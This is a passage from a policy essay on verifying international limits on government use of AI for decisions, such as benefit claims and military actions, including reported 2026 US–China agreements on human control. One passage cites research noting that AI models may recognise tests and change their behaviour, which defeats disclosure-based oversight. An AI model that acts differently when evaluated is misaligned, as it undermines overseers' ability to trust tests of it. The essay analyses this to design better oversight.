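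Officials delegate decisions to AI through ordinary office software. A caseworker who reads the whole medical file and a colleague who accepts the AI's recommendation unread use the same computer and leave the same signature. An office can move from careful review to routine approval without new hardware or any change to its software, and even an inspector in the room might not notice.

Full access to the software would solve only part of the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six ways of governing AI, including one modelled on nuclear inspections. It argues that disclosure works when the obstacle is trade secrecy, since an expert can assess a simple scoring tool once she is allowed to see it. Disclosure helps much less when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or when AI has become part of the oversight process itself. Foreign inspectors who used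 the host government's AI to search its logs would depend on the system they had come to check. The paper's ratings are hypotheses based on one analyst's judgments, but the danger of relying on the host's AI does not depend on them.

A treaty could avoid some of the difficulty of verification by requiring things that inspectors can watch. Inspectors could choose an office at short notice, have it switch off its AI system, and see whether the staff can decide 50 claims. They could also plant errors in the queue and count how many the caseworkers catch. A government could train a few teams to pass these tests, so the inspectors would have to choose both the office and the staff. Even then, the tests could not prove that no official relies too heavily on AI.

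Random visits still miss a lot. Suppose a government secretly lets AI decide every claim in 5 of its 100 benefit offices, and inspectors visit 10 offices a year. They have about a 42 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. If they recognise the cheating in only half of the offices where it happens, their chance of catching it falls to about 23 per cent a year. When cheating has the same chance *p* of detection every year, restraint holds in the original game if

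*d ≥ 1 / (1 + p)*

This gives about 0.71 for inspectors who recognise every case and 0.81 for those who miss half. Better tests can therefore help an agreement as much as more visits.

National audit offices are the most natural inspectors because they already have the right to demand records. But each would be checking its own state, and a foreign government might not trust the result, especially if that state's ruling party had chosen the chief auditor. Joint teams would be more convincing, but they would involve foreign auditors reading citizens' medical records. The foreign auditors could instead design the test, pick the files by number and watch local auditors run the test on copies without names. Some people could still be identified, so the rarest cases would need extra care.

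In a peer review, officials from other member states would visit, interview staff and write a public report. These reviewers understand the daily work better than diplomats do, and they may bring home ideas for their own offices. But they would see internal advice to ministers and perhaps a supplier's trade secrets. They also have a reason to soften their criticism, since the country they review this year may review theirs next year.

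Whistleblowers can report what neither auditors nor visitors can see. A caseworker, for example, knows whether she reads the files, but she may owe her employer confidentiality, and in a security agency she could go to prison for talking. The agreement could oblige each state to protect people who report violations to a named international body, though this would offer little protection in a country that punishes its critics. As an office replaces its staff with AI, fewer people remain who could report anything.

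Each of these methods would expose military secrets if used in defence. An adversary could use logs of targeting decisions to learn how quickly a military reacts and which evidence it trusts. This gives the states that most need an agreement the strongest reasons to refuse inspection.

### What the United States and China have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. During the visit, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two governments would meet by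 November.

The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides discussed AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). A government's slow loss of influence over its own offices would not trigger a warning about either of these.

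Trump also ruled out much of what an agreement with inspections would need. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In early November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

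Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue, so the Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange.

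Few details of the understanding are public, and VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

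Still, both governments have accepted the principle of human control in the function where they compete hardest. In a narrower precedent from November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is more ambitious and much harder to define because it covers many more decisions. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Requiring a human to be involved would not prevent that reliance.

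None of the reported commitments covers civil administration. Bessent's phrase about human judgment could cover a benefit office, but he did not mention government services. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The two countries would be unlikely to start with a shared rule on how each decides disability claims, and each can set its own rule without the other's agreement.

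### The case for faster adoption

Limits on delegation could also leave a government too weak to deal with AI. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that the states best able to transform their bureaucracies with AI and export their systems will gain power and influence. They will need capable officials to carry out projects such as doubling energy generation, and to manage an economy disrupted by AI. McBride, an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, also expects defence to depend on governments making better decisions faster.

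He points out that early investors in digital government have already influenced other countries. Many developing countries have adopted systems based on Indian technology, and China has exported its smart city technology. If the United States and Europe both fall behind, he thinks China could build the infrastructure for most of the world's digital governments. Democracies that agreed to limit delegation to AI would then buy their systems from China, which had not limited its own.

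Other supporters of faster adoption worry that a slow start makes a reckless rush more likely later, because a government with no experience of AI may suddenly need it. Such a government could not check AI companies' claims about their own safety tests, so the companies would in effect regulate themselves. One well-equipped agency, such as the military, might gain influence over all the others. A cyberattack might push ministers to automate in a hurry, with little testing and perhaps only two or three suppliers left to choose from.

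Critics reply that adoption can weaken regulation too. Ministers whose offices depend on an AI company may hesitate to restrict it. Governments may also fail to regulate AI because they do not want to, and better tools will not help with that. Supporters answer that a government with its own experts and several suppliers is harder to pressure. That seems right, but it is a stronger reason to hire people who understand AI than to let AI decide.

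McBride's best examples, such as digital identity and data exchange between agencies, don't require a machine to make decisions. Limiting AI by function can therefore answer much of his case. A government could use AI heavily to forecast electricity demand, test companies' models and find missing documents, while an official still decides whether to stop someone's benefits. Staff would gain experience with AI, and claimants could still take their objections to a person.

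Limiting delegation by function is an incomplete answer because functions overlap. A tool that forecasts electricity demand for an energy ministry also influences which power stations the minister considers building. Officials who get used to accepting AI summaries in one job will probably bring the habit to the next. Limits by function help least in cyber defence and combat, where a person may be too slow to take part in each decision. Officials would have to set the system's limits in advance and review its actions afterwards.

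### Starting with a smaller group

An agreement on welfare and similar services would not need the United States or China to join. If a dozen countries agreed that only officials could refuse benefits, a country outside the agreement that automated refusals would gain almost nothing at their expense. The audit offices that took part in the European parallel audit already know how to ask different governments the same questions. Their next audit could include a common set of planted errors and have one office in each country work without AI for a day.

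Members could also share evaluations of AI products, test cases and better terms from suppliers only with each other, and suspend a member that cheats. Suspension would be a better penalty than retaliation, because threatening to hand one's own citizens' claims to AI in response to another country doing so would be cruel and hard to believe. It would work only if membership is worth more to a government than what it saves by cheating. That seems achievable in welfare, where the saving is small.

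Loose groups seem able to grow quickly. Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, had 26 signatories within a year of its launch in December 2025, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization grew from 29 members to 37 between July and November 2026. Governments evidently do not feel they must choose one side in everything, since Kazakhstan has ties to both groups and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China days after signing a Pax Silica declaration.

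But Pax Silica is not binding, which may be part of why it grew so fast while the Council of Europe's treaty has only one ratification so far. A group that asked its members to accept inspections would probably grow more slowly. It could begin with drills whose results are published, and add foreign observers once members had seen that the results need not be embarrassing.

An agreement among a limited group of states would be much less useful in defence. European countries could agree among themselves to keep an officer in charge of every missile launch, but the agreement would protect them only if it included the countries whose missiles they fear.
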